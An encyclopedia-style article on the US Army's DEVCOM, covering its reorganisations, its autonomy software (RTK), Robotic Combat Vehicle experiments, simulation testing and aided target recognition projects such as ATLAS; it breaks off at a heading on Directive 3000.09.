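# The US Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM) and its work on AI and autonomy

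## What DEVCOM is and how its research reached the cross-functional teams

The US Army Combat Capabilities Development Command, or DEVCOM, is the Army's in-house organization for applied research and engineering. It is headquartered at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, and has been part of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command since October 2026. Its engineers work on guns, vehicles, aircraft, missiles, radios and protective clothing. They also work on software that lets vehicles drive themselves, enables sensors to pick out tanks, and helps commanders choose which weapon to fire.

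Program offices, not DEVCOM, buy the Army's weapons. They work under a civilian official at the Pentagon, and other organizations write the requirements that define what the Army needs. DEVCOM software can therefore work well and still never reach soldiers, because nobody has written a requirement for it or set aside money to produce it. From late 2017 until 2025 the Army tried to fix this problem with cross-functional teams, small groups in which requirements writers, engineers, testers and buyers worked together. Each team was responsible for one modernization priority.

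### From RDECOM to DEVCOM

DEVCOM began in October 2002 as the Research, Development and Engineering Command, or RDECOM. Until then the Army's laboratories had reported through several channels. Gen. Paul Kern, who ran Army Materiel Command, the headquarters for supply and maintenance, thought the laboratories took too long to get technology to soldiers and wanted them under one commander. RDECOM started as a provisional command, took operational control of the engineering centers in June 2003, and became a major subordinate command of Army Materiel Command in March 2004, with more than 17,000 military, civilian and contractor personnel.

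Fifteen years later Army leaders were still complaining that modernization was slow, and this time they blamed how the process was split up. Requirements writing sat inside Training and Doctrine Command, where it competed for attention with training, recruitment and military education, according to Military Times' *Inside the US Army's new modernization mega command* (2025). In 2018 the Army created Army Futures Command, a four-star headquarters in Austin, Texas, to bring the pieces together. According to the U.S. Army (2018), Training and Doctrine Command would transfer its requirements offices to the new command, and Army Materiel Command would transfer RDECOM and a smaller body, the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. The Army expected the units to stay at their existing sites.

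RDECOM formally came under new control on 1 July 2018, but the ceremony was not held until 31 January 2019, when the command took its present name and, at first, the abbreviation CCDC. It switched to "DEVCOM" in about 2021.

Counts of DEVCOM's parts vary between seven and eight, mostly because an analysis center came and went. RDECOM had six engineering centers and one laboratory. The former Materiel Systems Analysis Activity then joined as an eighth member, and eight is the number that Sarantinos (2022), in *DEVCOM at the forefront of building the Army of 2030*, gives. In March 2026 the Army activated a new Transformation Decision Analysis Center, which absorbed that eighth member and sits beside DEVCOM instead of inside it. Seven remain:

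- The Armaments Center, at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, develops guns, ammunition and fire control, and worked on FIRESTORM, software that recommends a weapon for each target.
- The Aviation and Missile Center, at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, covers helicopters, missiles and launched effects, which are small drones released from an aircraft or vehicle.
- The C5ISR Center, at Aberdeen, develops networks and sensors. (The initials stand for command, control, computers, communications, cyber, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.)
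- The Ground Vehicle Systems Center, at Detroit Arsenal in Michigan, develops vehicle technology, including driving software for the Robotic Combat Vehicle.
- The Chemical Biological Center, also at Aberdeen, works on detecting chemical and biological agents and protecting soldiers from them.
- The Soldier Center, at Natick in Massachusetts, develops clothing, rations and personal equipment.
- The Army Research Laboratory, at Adelphi in Maryland, does the fundamental research on which the centers draw.

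DEVCOM's page now lists an eighth organization, the AI Integration Center in Pittsburgh, though its origin and job differ from those of the engineering centers. The nearest recent official figure for DEVCOM's size covers its whole parent command, which had more than 25,000 people in February 2026, according to Borgeson (2026), in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM*. That total also includes medical researchers, experimenters and requirements staff, so it is only an upper limit for DEVCOM.

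### How a priority became a research project

The Pentagon divides its science and technology money into three categories. Basic research (6.1 in the budget) is the study of phenomena without a particular product in mind. Applied research (6.2) aims at a recognized military need, such as telling a truck from a tank in a thermal image. Advanced technology development (6.3) covers components and prototypes and their testing in simulations or field experiments. The laboratory does much of the basic research, while the engineering centers work mainly with 6.2 and 6.3 money and with fees from program offices that hire their engineers. Money in categories 6.4 and above pays for developing systems that the Army intends to field, and a program office normally controls it.

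Congress approves these funds in separate lines, so a center cannot use its research budget to develop a promising prototype until it is ready for production. The organization that takes it over must have planned for it. Because the Pentagon drafts its budgets about two years before it spends the money, that planning has to start before the research is finished.

The cross-functional teams were meant to get that planning done early. The Army had settled on six priorities: long-range precision fires, a next-generation combat vehicle, future vertical lift (new helicopters and related aircraft), the network, air and missile defense, and soldier lethality. Each priority had a team, and two more teams worked on needs shared across the priorities, one on positioning and navigation when satellite signals fail and the other on simulated training. The teams reported to Futures Command and were very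 small. Brig. Gen. Wally Rugen, who led the aviation team, said it had never had more than about eight people (Freedberg, 2018, *Inside Army Futures Command*).

DEVCOM reorganized so that cross-functional teams of eight people, too small to run research programs themselves, could tell it what to work on. Maj. Gen. Cedric Wins, who commanded it when its name changed, described the arrangement in a series of "road map" articles in 2018 and 2019, each about one priority. In the aviation article, the U.S. Army's *CCDC's Road Map to Modernizing the Army*, Wins wrote that the command had reorganized its portfolio and management to match the priorities and had named a lead center for each. The Aviation and Missile Center led work on future vertical lift, and other centers contributed. A dedicated science and technology representative gave the vertical lift team aviation expertise and access to the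 laboratories.

A need then became a project in roughly this way. The team described a capability the Army lacked, working with the directorate that wrote formal requirements in that field. The science representative told the team which projects in the centers might supply it and how far along they were. The lead center assembled a program from its own projects and those of its sister centers, and Futures Command weighed that program against other priorities when drafting its budget proposals. The engineers kept their supervisors, and the research money stayed in research budget lines. The team influenced the work by setting the goal and the date, and by making it awkward for a center to defend a project that served no priority.

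Wins headed the organization he was describing, and the articles explain how the system should work, with little on how often it did. They do make plain that influence was supposed to run in both directions. Joe Welch, then director of the C5ISR Center, was explicit about this in 2022. Sarantinos reports him saying that the center presented its own solutions and commercial ones to show what requirements documents might need to specify for the technology to be achievable. This is useful because the Army has a history of writing requirements that no contractor could meet. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a center that advises on a requirement may also hope to supply the technology that meets it. Presenting commercial products partly addresses that conflict.

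Experiments gave the teams firmer evidence than advice alone. The largest was Project Convergence, a series that Futures Command began in 2020 to connect sensors, weapons and command posts across the armed services. For the 2022 event, DEVCOM ran a "Technology Gateway" for industry. Army staff evaluated 53 technologies, met with each company individually, and used some of the products in the land and maritime scenarios. DEVCOM has since made this kind of intake permanent through a process called Synchronized Persistent Army Experimentation. Companies can submit a technology at any time, and experiment organizers can search the submissions. A shared repository records the results, how each technology matches requirements, and any handover to a center.

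None of this amounts to transition, the Army's term for a program office taking over a technology to buy and field it. Transition needs an approved requirement, a budget line in the right year, a program manager willing to accept the technical risk, and enough documentation and software rights for a contractor to continue the work. A cross-functional team could help with all of these but could not guarantee them. The technology also has to be mature, and Congress's auditors thought the Army's standard for maturity was too low.

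### How ready is ready enough

The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a scale of nine technology readiness levels. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operations. The dispute was over levels 6 and 7. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a "relevant" environment, which reproduces the important conditions of use. At level 7, they have demonstrated it in an operational environment. For a self-driving vehicle, this is roughly the difference between a well-prepared test course and a field exercise with mud, dust, radio interference and soldiers who did not design the software.

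In a January 2019 report, the Government Accountability Office examined whether the new Futures Command followed leading practices. It found that the Army sometimes planned to start developing a weapon system at technology readiness level 6, and recommended that the command demonstrate technologies in an operational environment before starting development. It based this recommendation on two decades of auditing Army programs. When development starts with immature technology, engineers are still inventing while a contractor is already building, and the program tends to run late, cost more or deliver less than the Army wanted. The Defense Department agreed with the recommendation.

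The Army agreed with the auditors' advice, but following it was harder. Federal law requires only a demonstration in a relevant environment before a major program enters development, so the Army was not breaking any rule. Research money usually takes a technology to about level 6. Reaching level 7 requires realistic prototypes, troops and long trials, which are expensive, and the work comes when the research budget is running out and the program budget may not have begun. To follow the advice, either a center had to keep a project longer or a program office had to start paying before it had a program. The advice also conflicted with the purpose of Futures Command, which was to go faster.

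### Who had the last word on research

The question of maturity also involved one of authority. Federal law puts a civilian, the assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology, in charge of supervising Army acquisition and technology. Futures Command owned the laboratories and the requirements writers, but the program managers answered to the assistant secretary. The Army's early instructions left it unclear how far the new command could direct the whole process. A November 2020 directive favored Futures Command, describing it as the leader of the modernization enterprise, with a large say over research priorities.

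That arrangement changed in 2022, when Christine Wormuth, who had become Army secretary in May 2021, signed a directive to remove what she saw as ambiguity in the roles of Futures Command and the Army's acquisition office. Defense Daily's *New Army Memo Narrows Futures Command's Role, Reasserts ASA (ALT)'s Responsibilities* reported that the directive narrowed the command's role and restored the acquisition office as the lead for programs of record, meaning programs with an approved requirement and their own budget line. The directive also returned supervision of research to the secretariat. DEVCOM stayed inside Futures Command, but the head of Futures Command in Austin no longer had the stronger claim to decide what DEVCOM's research was for. Wormuth also moved control of investment to Army headquarters.

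Some critics told Military Times that these changes gutted the idea of the command. Another told Breaking Defense (2025) that the idea had never been fairly tested, because Futures Command depended on getting acquisition authority and did not get it. The second complaint fits the cross-functional teams fairly well, since they included buyers whose money and careers were controlled by another chain of command.

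Futures Command's record over seven years is mixed. Gen. Mark Milley, who proposed the command as Army chief of staff, said in 2022 that it had turned more programs into reality in two years than the Army had in the previous four. Some of those programs were already in development when the command opened. The Army canceled two of the most ambitious efforts under the priorities, a new scout helicopter and a long-range cannon. After its first commander retired in 2021, Futures Command had an acting commander for almost a year.

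### The teams dissolve and DEVCOM moves twice

On 2 October 2025 the Army merged Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command to form the Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. Its first commander, Gen. David Hodne, said the merger would unite the people who design the future force with those who train it. DEVCOM, which had reported to a four-star general, now reported to a three-star general at Futures and Concepts Command, one of T2COM's three subordinate commands. Futures and Concepts Command held its ceremony on 12 February 2026, but the order read there dated its activation to October 2025, according to Military Times' *Army marks elevation of Futures and Concepts to full command* (2026).

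The Army combined the cross-functional teams with the older directorates that wrote requirements to form nine Future Capability Directorates. These cover aviation, command and control, cyber, fires, intelligence, maneuver, medicine, protection and sustainment. The U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command says on its official page that the new structure improves unity of command and reduces redundancy. Both claims are plausible, since a team and a directorate had often worked on the same requirement in parallel. The merger also had a disadvantage, because a cross-functional team had one priority and a general whose job was to push it, while a directorate is responsible for an entire field, including old equipment. However, DEVCOM and the directorates now had the same commander, whereas before they had shared one only at the four-star level.

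In October 2025, the Army began grouping its programs under portfolio acquisition executives. According to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, these executives answer to T2COM for requirements and to the assistant secretary for acquisition. This formally ties buyers to the people who write requirements, which is close to what the cross-functional teams had attempted by persuasion, although civilians kept the legal authority to buy.

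A year later, on 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star military command for autonomous warfare. Telle also told the assistant secretary to put a single office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The Army formed FASCOM by redesignating Futures and Concepts Command, with DEVCOM as one of its subordinate commands, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*. FASCOM's first tasks include developing autonomous artillery, watercraft, armored reconnaissance and obstacle-breaching units for a corps, a formation of several divisions.

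It is less clear to whom FASCOM answers. On 24 October the parent command's official page still carried the old name and described its work as feeding into T2COM. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes it as the Army's component under the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command. Both descriptions can be true, because a military organization may belong to one headquarters for administration and serve another for operations, but the tie to T2COM is unconfirmed. The single buying office may matter more to DEVCOM's engineers than the chain of command, since a center with new autonomy software would know which office to approach.

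### The AI Integration Center

While DEVCOM's centers worked on AI for particular weapons and vehicles, the Army set up a separate office for AI in general. It activated its AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 1 February 2019, the day after RDECOM changed its name, and placed it directly under Futures Command. The task force's first priorities were modest and mostly far from combat. *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (Maderer, 2019) lists them as maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and disaster relief.

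By October 2021 the task force had become the AI Integration Center and was advising the cross-functional teams. It identified technologies that a team might use and drew up roadmaps for developing them. *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* (Park, 2021) describes a consultation with one team that led from a concept to a working system in 10 months, in time for Project Convergence 2020, which is quick by Army standards. But Park, who worked for the center, does not name the system or report how it performed, and a system ready for an experiment would need further development before a program office would buy it.

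The center's AI Scholar program leads to a master's or doctoral degree in fields such as data engineering and autonomous systems, and its AI Technician program leads to a 12-month certificate. In September 2022 the center graduated its first 25 scholars and a second cohort of 16 technicians (Chapman, 2022, *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates*). Those 41 graduates are few for an army of several hundred thousand, but enough to staff a sizable software group. Graduating soldiers then spend two to three years at the center building AI products. The center also offers shorter courses for senior leaders and everyday users.

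The center still belonged directly to Futures Command at the time of that graduation. By November 2026 DEVCOM listed it as its own, so the transfer happened sometime in the four years between. DEVCOM now has the center train the workforce, integrate AI into Army operations and develop products.

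## Ground Vehicle Systems Center: driving software and the Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Ground Vehicle Systems Center spent more than 12 years writing software to let Army vehicles drive themselves. Its main product was the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), an autonomy stack, which is the layers of software a vehicle uses to sense its surroundings, locate itself, plan a path and steer. The government owned the code, and the Army meant to run it on both supply trucks and armed robots. In December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer confirmed that RTK had ended, and the Army now looks to companies for driving software.

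RTK was a library of modules. The center issued a new core version every year, and each vehicle project took the parts it needed, according to *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* (Aliotta, 2021). More than 40 outside organizations had used RTK by 2021. The modules ran on a military version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools and conventions that separate programs on a robot use to exchange messages. For example, a laser-scanner module publishes its readings in a standard format that any other module can use, so engineers can replace one part without rewriting the rest.

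The first generation of ROS came out of research laboratories, relied on one central program to connect all the others, and had little protection against intruders. ROS 2 lets modules find each other directly and adds encryption and access control. In *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture*, Thomasmeyer, St. John and colleagues (2024) describe a government-owned architecture built on ROS 2, which they first presented in 2020. They wanted research code to start with the structure that a program of record needs for safety and cybersecurity. A program office could then require compatibility with the architecture and give manufacturers a future version of RTK to build on, while the manufacturers stayed responsible for the finished software.

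### From a sensor reading to a steering command

When a robot is told to drive to a point a kilometer away, its cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scan the ground ahead. Perception modules filter the readings and sort them into surfaces and objects. Other modules estimate the vehicle's position from satellite signals, wheel rotation and motion sensors. Off-road driving software typically combines all this in a map that gives each patch of ground a penalty, low for packed dirt and prohibitive for a tree trunk. A planner searches the map for the path with the lowest total penalty that the vehicle can physically follow. A controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, measures how the vehicle responds and corrects the error, and then the cycle repeats.

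A car on a road can rely heavily on painted lines and a flat surface to judge where it can drive. Off the road, a laser return may come from tall grass that the vehicle can push through or from a stump that will stop it. Jeffrey Langhout, then the center's director, said in AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster* that the Army's robots had no sensor that could distinguish a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep.

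The center bought modules to address such problems one at a time. In December 2021 six companies won a total of $4.3 million to add functions to RTK and to its companion, the Warfighter Machine Interface, through which soldiers direct the robots. *Six companies get Army awards to expand ground vehicle autonomy* (Sterenfeld, 2022) describes two of the projects. Stratom was to write software for recognizing dust and vegetation in front of the sensors. Neya Systems was to make the planner account for where both tracks of a tracked vehicle would fall, so that the vehicle could drive faster. Robots at the time drove slowly and cautiously, and Neya's long-term goal was for them to drive as fast as an experienced soldier would.

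Stratom's terms gave the Army what it wanted from ownership, including the right to use the modules on any future vehicle, forever, and to hire another company to upgrade them. Stratom also had to document the code well enough for outsiders to read it. Army officials expected this arrangement to make new functions cheaper and let small companies compete, since a firm could sell one good module without building a whole driving system.

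### Convoys, a missile launcher and tunnel robots

The easiest job for RTK was leader-follower driving, in which several unmanned trucks follow one driven by a soldier, who makes the hard choices about the route. After a trial at a base in Kuwait in 2023, the Army took a convoy onto Saudi highways in 2024, but the software registered speed bumps and bridges as obstacles, and trucks stopped or dropped out of robotic mode. They needed a safety driver at the wheel, escort vehicles and reduced speeds, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024). The center's director, Michael Cadieux, confirmed the problems and said engineers were revising the rules for when a truck should stop or hand over control.

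The Army was already retiring that version, called Expedient Leader Follower. In December 2023 it had ordered four prototypes from each of three companies for a separate Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System, at a base price of $14.8 million (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*).

The Marine Corps also adopted the Expedient Leader Follower convoy software for ROGUE Fires, as Aliotta (2021) reported in *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*. ROGUE Fires is an anti-ship missile launcher on an uncrewed version of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a light armored truck. By 2025 the launcher was in production, but with a self-driving system from the company Forterra, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*.

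A smaller version, RTK Lite, grew out of robots for exploring tunnels. In a December 2021 demonstration in Missouri, the robots mapped underground spaces and navigated without satellite signals. By then, the center had signed an agreement to move RTK Lite into a program of record, the Enhanced Robotic Payload (Aliotta, 2021, *Army demos advancements in robotics operations in subterranean environments*). Although the agreement did not mean RTK Lite had been fielded, most of the center's autonomy work did not get that far.

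### Soldiers try the combat robots

The Robotic Combat Vehicle was the most ambitious use of the driving software. The Army originally wanted light, medium and heavy versions to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Next Generation Combat Vehicle team and the center had soldiers try prototypes before writing final requirements.

At Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020, a platoon-sized group used two control vehicles based on the Bradley fighting vehicle to direct four robots built from M113 armored personnel carriers. Roque, in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, reports that the map of the robots' locations worked very well, but the weapons needed better stabilization and the target recognition software worked only when the vehicle stood still. Soldiers drove the robots remotely, though they could also set a waypoint and let a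 robot find its own way there. When driving remotely, they could not feel a robot start to sink into sand or tilt too far, as they could in a Humvee.

The other limit was radio range. The robots could operate a little over a kilometer from their controllers on flat ground, and less in dense forest. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led the cross-functional team, hoped to reach 1,500 to 2,000 meters by relaying the signal through a tethered drone. He called the experiment "100 percent successful" because the Army had learned from it, a standard that doesn't measure how well the robots performed. The Army concluded that robots would help a unit once three technologies had matured: a dependable control link, stabilized sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement.

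Engineers at DEVCOM's C5ISR Center tested the radio link by driving radios through open, wooded and urban terrain under simulated jamming. They found that directional antennas strengthened the signal toward friendly forces and helped block jammers, according to Douglas in *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*. The Army meanwhile postponed the second soldier experiment to 2022 and planned to install autonomy software on the new prototypes before it began.

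That experiment, at Fort Hood, Texas, had three times as many vehicles, with six control vehicles and 12 robots spread over four platoons. The robots included purpose-built light and medium prototypes. For about five weeks, cavalry soldiers trained on them and then practiced reconnaissance and security missions in heat and dust against another cavalry unit. The robots ran RTK, although the Army was still moving over from an older stack written for resupply convoys. *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022) quotes staff who said soldiers were growing comfortable with sending robots into risky areas. The article, written for the Army while the experiment was under way, does not report how often a soldier had to take over, so readers cannot tell from it how autonomous the robots were.

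Maj. Cory Wallace, who led robotics requirements for the cross-functional team, said that soldier feedback had defined every vehicle requirement so far. The Army narrowed its plans around this time, opening a new competition in 2022 for a single version of the vehicle. In September 2023, four companies won a combined $24.7 million to build two prototypes each. It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from soldier feedback and how much from the budget.

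A 2024 experiment more clearly shaped the requirements. Soldiers used prototypes at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence. Running two robots required one control vehicle carrying a driver and four operators, two for each robot. The crew had to stay within 1,000 to 2,000 meters of the robots in the open and about 500 meters among trees or buildings, which left them in range of the weapons the robots were supposed to face in their place. Breaking Defense's *Army looks to limit early Robotic Combat Vehicle missions* quotes Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman, by then head of the team, saying that the exercise had supplied some of the technical limits the team was trying to set for distance and network use.

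Satellite links would extend the range but add delay. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's program office for ground combat systems, worried about delays above 250 milliseconds. At 20 miles an hour a robot covers more than two meters in that time, so a remote driver is always reacting to a position the robot has already left. Better autonomy would have eased the problem by reducing how much soldiers had to steer by radio. Dean did not expect much autonomy in the first robots, so soldiers would have had to control nearly every move remotely. The Army began considering simpler jobs for the robots, such as laying smoke.

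### What 128 simulated drives found

Field experiments with a dozen robots cannot cover every combination of software, weather and light, so the center also paid for research on testing in simulation. In *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025), Samak, Samak and colleagues worked through an example with engineers from Clemson University, the software company MathWorks and the center. They tested a deliberately simple driving program, separate from RTK, on a virtual copy of a Polaris RZR, a light off-road vehicle. In the test, the vehicle drives along a forest dirt road until it meets a herd of animals and has to brake.

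The researchers wrote two versions of each of three parts of the program. The perception part used either an older or a newer object detector, the planner braked either abruptly or smoothly, and the controller either switched between fixed throttle and fixed brake or adjusted the throttle gradually. They ran each of the eight resulting variants under 16 conditions, covering four times of day in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, for a total of 128 cases.

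A case had to meet four requirements. The program had to register more than one detection during the drive, and the vehicle had to avoid hitting anything. Peak jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, had to stay below 6 meters per second cubed for the passengers' comfort, and the average speed error had to stay within 1 meter per second. In one successful run on a foggy morning, the vehicle stopped about 13 meters from the herd with a peak jerk of 4.94.

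Most runs went worse. The pass rates that Samak and colleagues report convert to these counts:

| Time of day | Cases | Detection passed | No collision | All four passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 32 | 32 | 26 | 9 |
| 1 p.m. | 32 | 32 | 22 | 2 |
| 4 p.m. | 32 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Midnight | 32 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 128 | 105 | 61 | 11 |

Only 52 cases met the comfort limit, and only 26 met the speed limit. The paper states that the program met its primary objectives, detection and safety, in most cases. This is wrong for safety, since the paper's own figures show that the vehicle avoided a collision in 61 of 128 cases, or 48 percent. Meeting the detection requirement was also weak evidence of safety, because every 1 p.m. case met it and ten of them still ended in a collision.

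The method is still useful because it shows which part to change and what the change will make worse. The gradual controller met the comfort limit in 51 of 64 cases, compared with 1 of 64 for the switching controller, but it avoided collisions in only 22 cases, compared with 39. It met all four requirements in 10 cases, compared with 1, so an engineer who looked only at that total would choose it even though it crashed more often.

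This simulation had a single road and a single kind of emergency, and it included no jamming and no enemy. It treated the ground as a fixed surface with friction, so it could not test a case like Langhout's puddle. In *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters*, Samak, Samak and colleagues (2024) showed how to run such cases in parallel, because running them one after another can take days. They also warned that most existing simulators suit roads, and that software developed in them needs considerable rework before it drives well in the field.

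### Who should write the code

By 2024 the Army was also pursuing a commercial alternative to RTK. Breaking Defense reported that the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, received 110 responses to two solicitations and chose eight firms. Forterra, Kodiak Robotics, Neya Systems and Overland AI would work on navigation, Applied Intuition and Scale AI on machine learning, and Anduril and Palantir on integrating the software. Army Research Laboratory researchers helped Overland AI field-test its software that June.

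Companies complained that nobody had told them how this work would reach the Robotic Combat Vehicle, given that the Army still planned to use RTK. Dean answered that he was assembling a toolkit in which each tool might come from a different company, so that the Army would not depend on any one of them. He also objected to software sold as a service, because the government would have to pay every time it wanted a change. One option was to buy an algorithm for a single payment and add it to RTK.

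That offer had little appeal for a company whose business was maintaining and improving a complete driving system. Industry critics doubted that the government could build a self-driving vehicle, and one accused the Army of calling commercial software too expensive without asking for volume prices. Federal law also favors commercial products where they are feasible. The Senate Armed Services Committee sided with the companies and urged the Army to reexamine its spending on RTK.

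The Saudi convoy supported the critics' case, but commercial software was not obviously ready either. After an Army assessment of off-road software in June 2024, an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In November Dean called the current technology "not that great" and said it needed many interventions by soldiers, according to Minadeo's *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts* (2024). If neither side had a finished product, it mattered more which would improve faster, and companies had the advantage because they could spread the cost over other customers. But once the Army depended on a supplier, it could lose control over the price and over changes to the software.

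### The Army turns to companies

The Army canceled the vehicle program before the argument was settled. In March 2025 industry sources heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. By then Army leaders were looking for programs to cut, and in May Dean told staff by email that development would stop and that the future of the robotic software was unknown. An Army source told Breaking Defense that the service did not want to commit to one vendor at almost $3 million per vehicle (*Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*). Sen. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the cancellation a mistake. In August the Army asked industry for a robot costing no more than $650,000.

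Later that month the Army awarded about $15.5 million to Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI. The companies were to install their own driving software on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck, and give prototypes to soldiers for evaluation in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Within a month the Army let each company use whichever vehicle it preferred. An industry official told Breaking Defense that the truck's deficiencies made it a poor candidate for driverless use (*Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*, 2025). The Army also said it would now judge the software on how well it performed a mission instead of how it connected to other software.

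RTK's end became public that December, when Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, confirmed it in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). He said he did not want to create "an RTK for the sky." The Army would look for companies suited to particular missions, such as breaching obstacles or reconnaissance, and ask them to comment on a common reference architecture. The Leader-Follower truck program continued under new management.

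RTK is no longer the Army's common driving software, though the Army keeps its rights to modules such as Stratom's. The center remains part of DEVCOM. In 2025 it worked with Clemson on methods of testing driving software, which the Army needs regardless of who writes the software.

An office called Capability Program Executive (CPE) Mission Autonomy, under Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, is now responsible for buying. According to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), the office prefers to adopt industry products, then to adapt them where possible, and to develop software only if it must. It is at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and has staff in Warren, Michigan, where the center is located. Its mission teams work with particular divisions to define needs and run experiments, much as the cross-functional teams did, but they are part of the organization that buys the equipment. The Army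 has given up RTK's driving code but still wants common standards and a common way to control different robots, which were part of the case for RTK. Acting Secretary Telle's October 2026 order for a single buying office may change the arrangement again.

The Army does not appear to have published results from the soldier evaluation planned for May 2026. Most public information about that year's demonstrations comes from the companies. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* repeats the company's account of two vehicles crossing berms, ditches and minefields in Morocco alongside American troops. Overland AI also reports that soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division used four of its vehicles for resupply and other missions in a brigade training rotation. Both accounts suggest that commercial software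 can now handle ground that troubled the earlier robots, but they are weak evidence of reliability because they come from the seller.

Contracts are firmer evidence of demand. In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded a $20 million contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles (Seck, 2026, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*). In August the Army chose six companies, including Overland AI and Forterra, to build robots that carry supplies to infantry at the front and bring casualties back. An Army unit will test these robots in early 2027, before the Army decides whether to produce them (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). In November the Army began preparing trials of commercial self-driving cars and vans on the roads of Fort Benning and Fort Hood, with people at the wheel for the first weeks while the vehicles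 map their routes.

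## Armaments Center and C5ISR Center: finding targets and recommending weapons

DEVCOM's C5ISR Center built aided target recognition, software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor data and shows them to a person. Its Armaments Center built fire control, which aims a gun and chooses its ammunition, and weapon pairing, which recommends one of the available weapons for a given target. The centers' two best-known projects were ATLAS, for vehicle crews, and FIRESTORM, for commanders. Army officials said that a person decides whether to fire in both projects. Neither appears to have become a program of record.

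### From an infrared image to the trigger

In an Abrams tank, the commander scans for threats and picks one for the gunner. The gunner centers the sight on it, selects a gun and ammunition type, measures the range with a laser and fires. The crew repeats these steps for each target. The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System, or ATLAS, automates most of them, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020).

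The C5ISR Center supplied a rotating infrared sensor for the top of the turret and a machine-learning program that searches its images for enemy soldiers and vehicles. Engineers have to decide how sure such a program must be before it reports a target, because a low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one causes it to miss real targets. ATLAS shows a close-up of each possible target on the left edge of a touchscreen.

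When the operator taps one of these pictures, the Armaments Center's fire control swings the gun onto the target and recommends ammunition. When a reporter tapped a group of dummy infantry, the system recommended a burst of exploding shells, with detonation points matched to the shape of the formation, according to Breaking Defense (2020). For a vehicle, it recommended a single armor-piercing round. The operator can accept the recommendation, change it or disengage. The center also planned to add software that ranks targets by how dangerous they are.

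A person therefore chooses which candidate to aim at and then whether to shoot, but the software selects which candidates appear on the list. Dawne Deaver, who led the project at the C5ISR Center, said soldiers could always override ATLAS and would judge whether a target was a threat. C4ISRNET noted that crews would still need training to check the system's recommendations and to operate manually if it broke down.

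### The 2019 notice to industry

The public first heard of ATLAS through a February 2019 notice inviting companies to an industry day at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Inside Defense reported that the Army wanted to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" ("engage" means attack) at least three times faster than crews could manually. The two A's in ATLAS then stood for "Advanced" and "Automated," and the notice also called for "autonomous target acquisition technology," according to Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program*.

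The news site Quartz ran a headline about tanks becoming "AI-powered killing machines." The Army began drafting new talking points, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). It also added a paragraph to the notice that placed the program under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and denied that the policy had changed. Quartz quotes the paragraph in *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* By October 2020 the Army was using "Aided" in place of "Automated."

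Many readers may have assumed that the new paragraph guaranteed more than it did. In *Fear & Loathing In AI* (Freedberg, 2019), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works on military technology, said that the directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Freedberg also reported that the announcement had blindsided the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

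### What Directive 3000.09 requires

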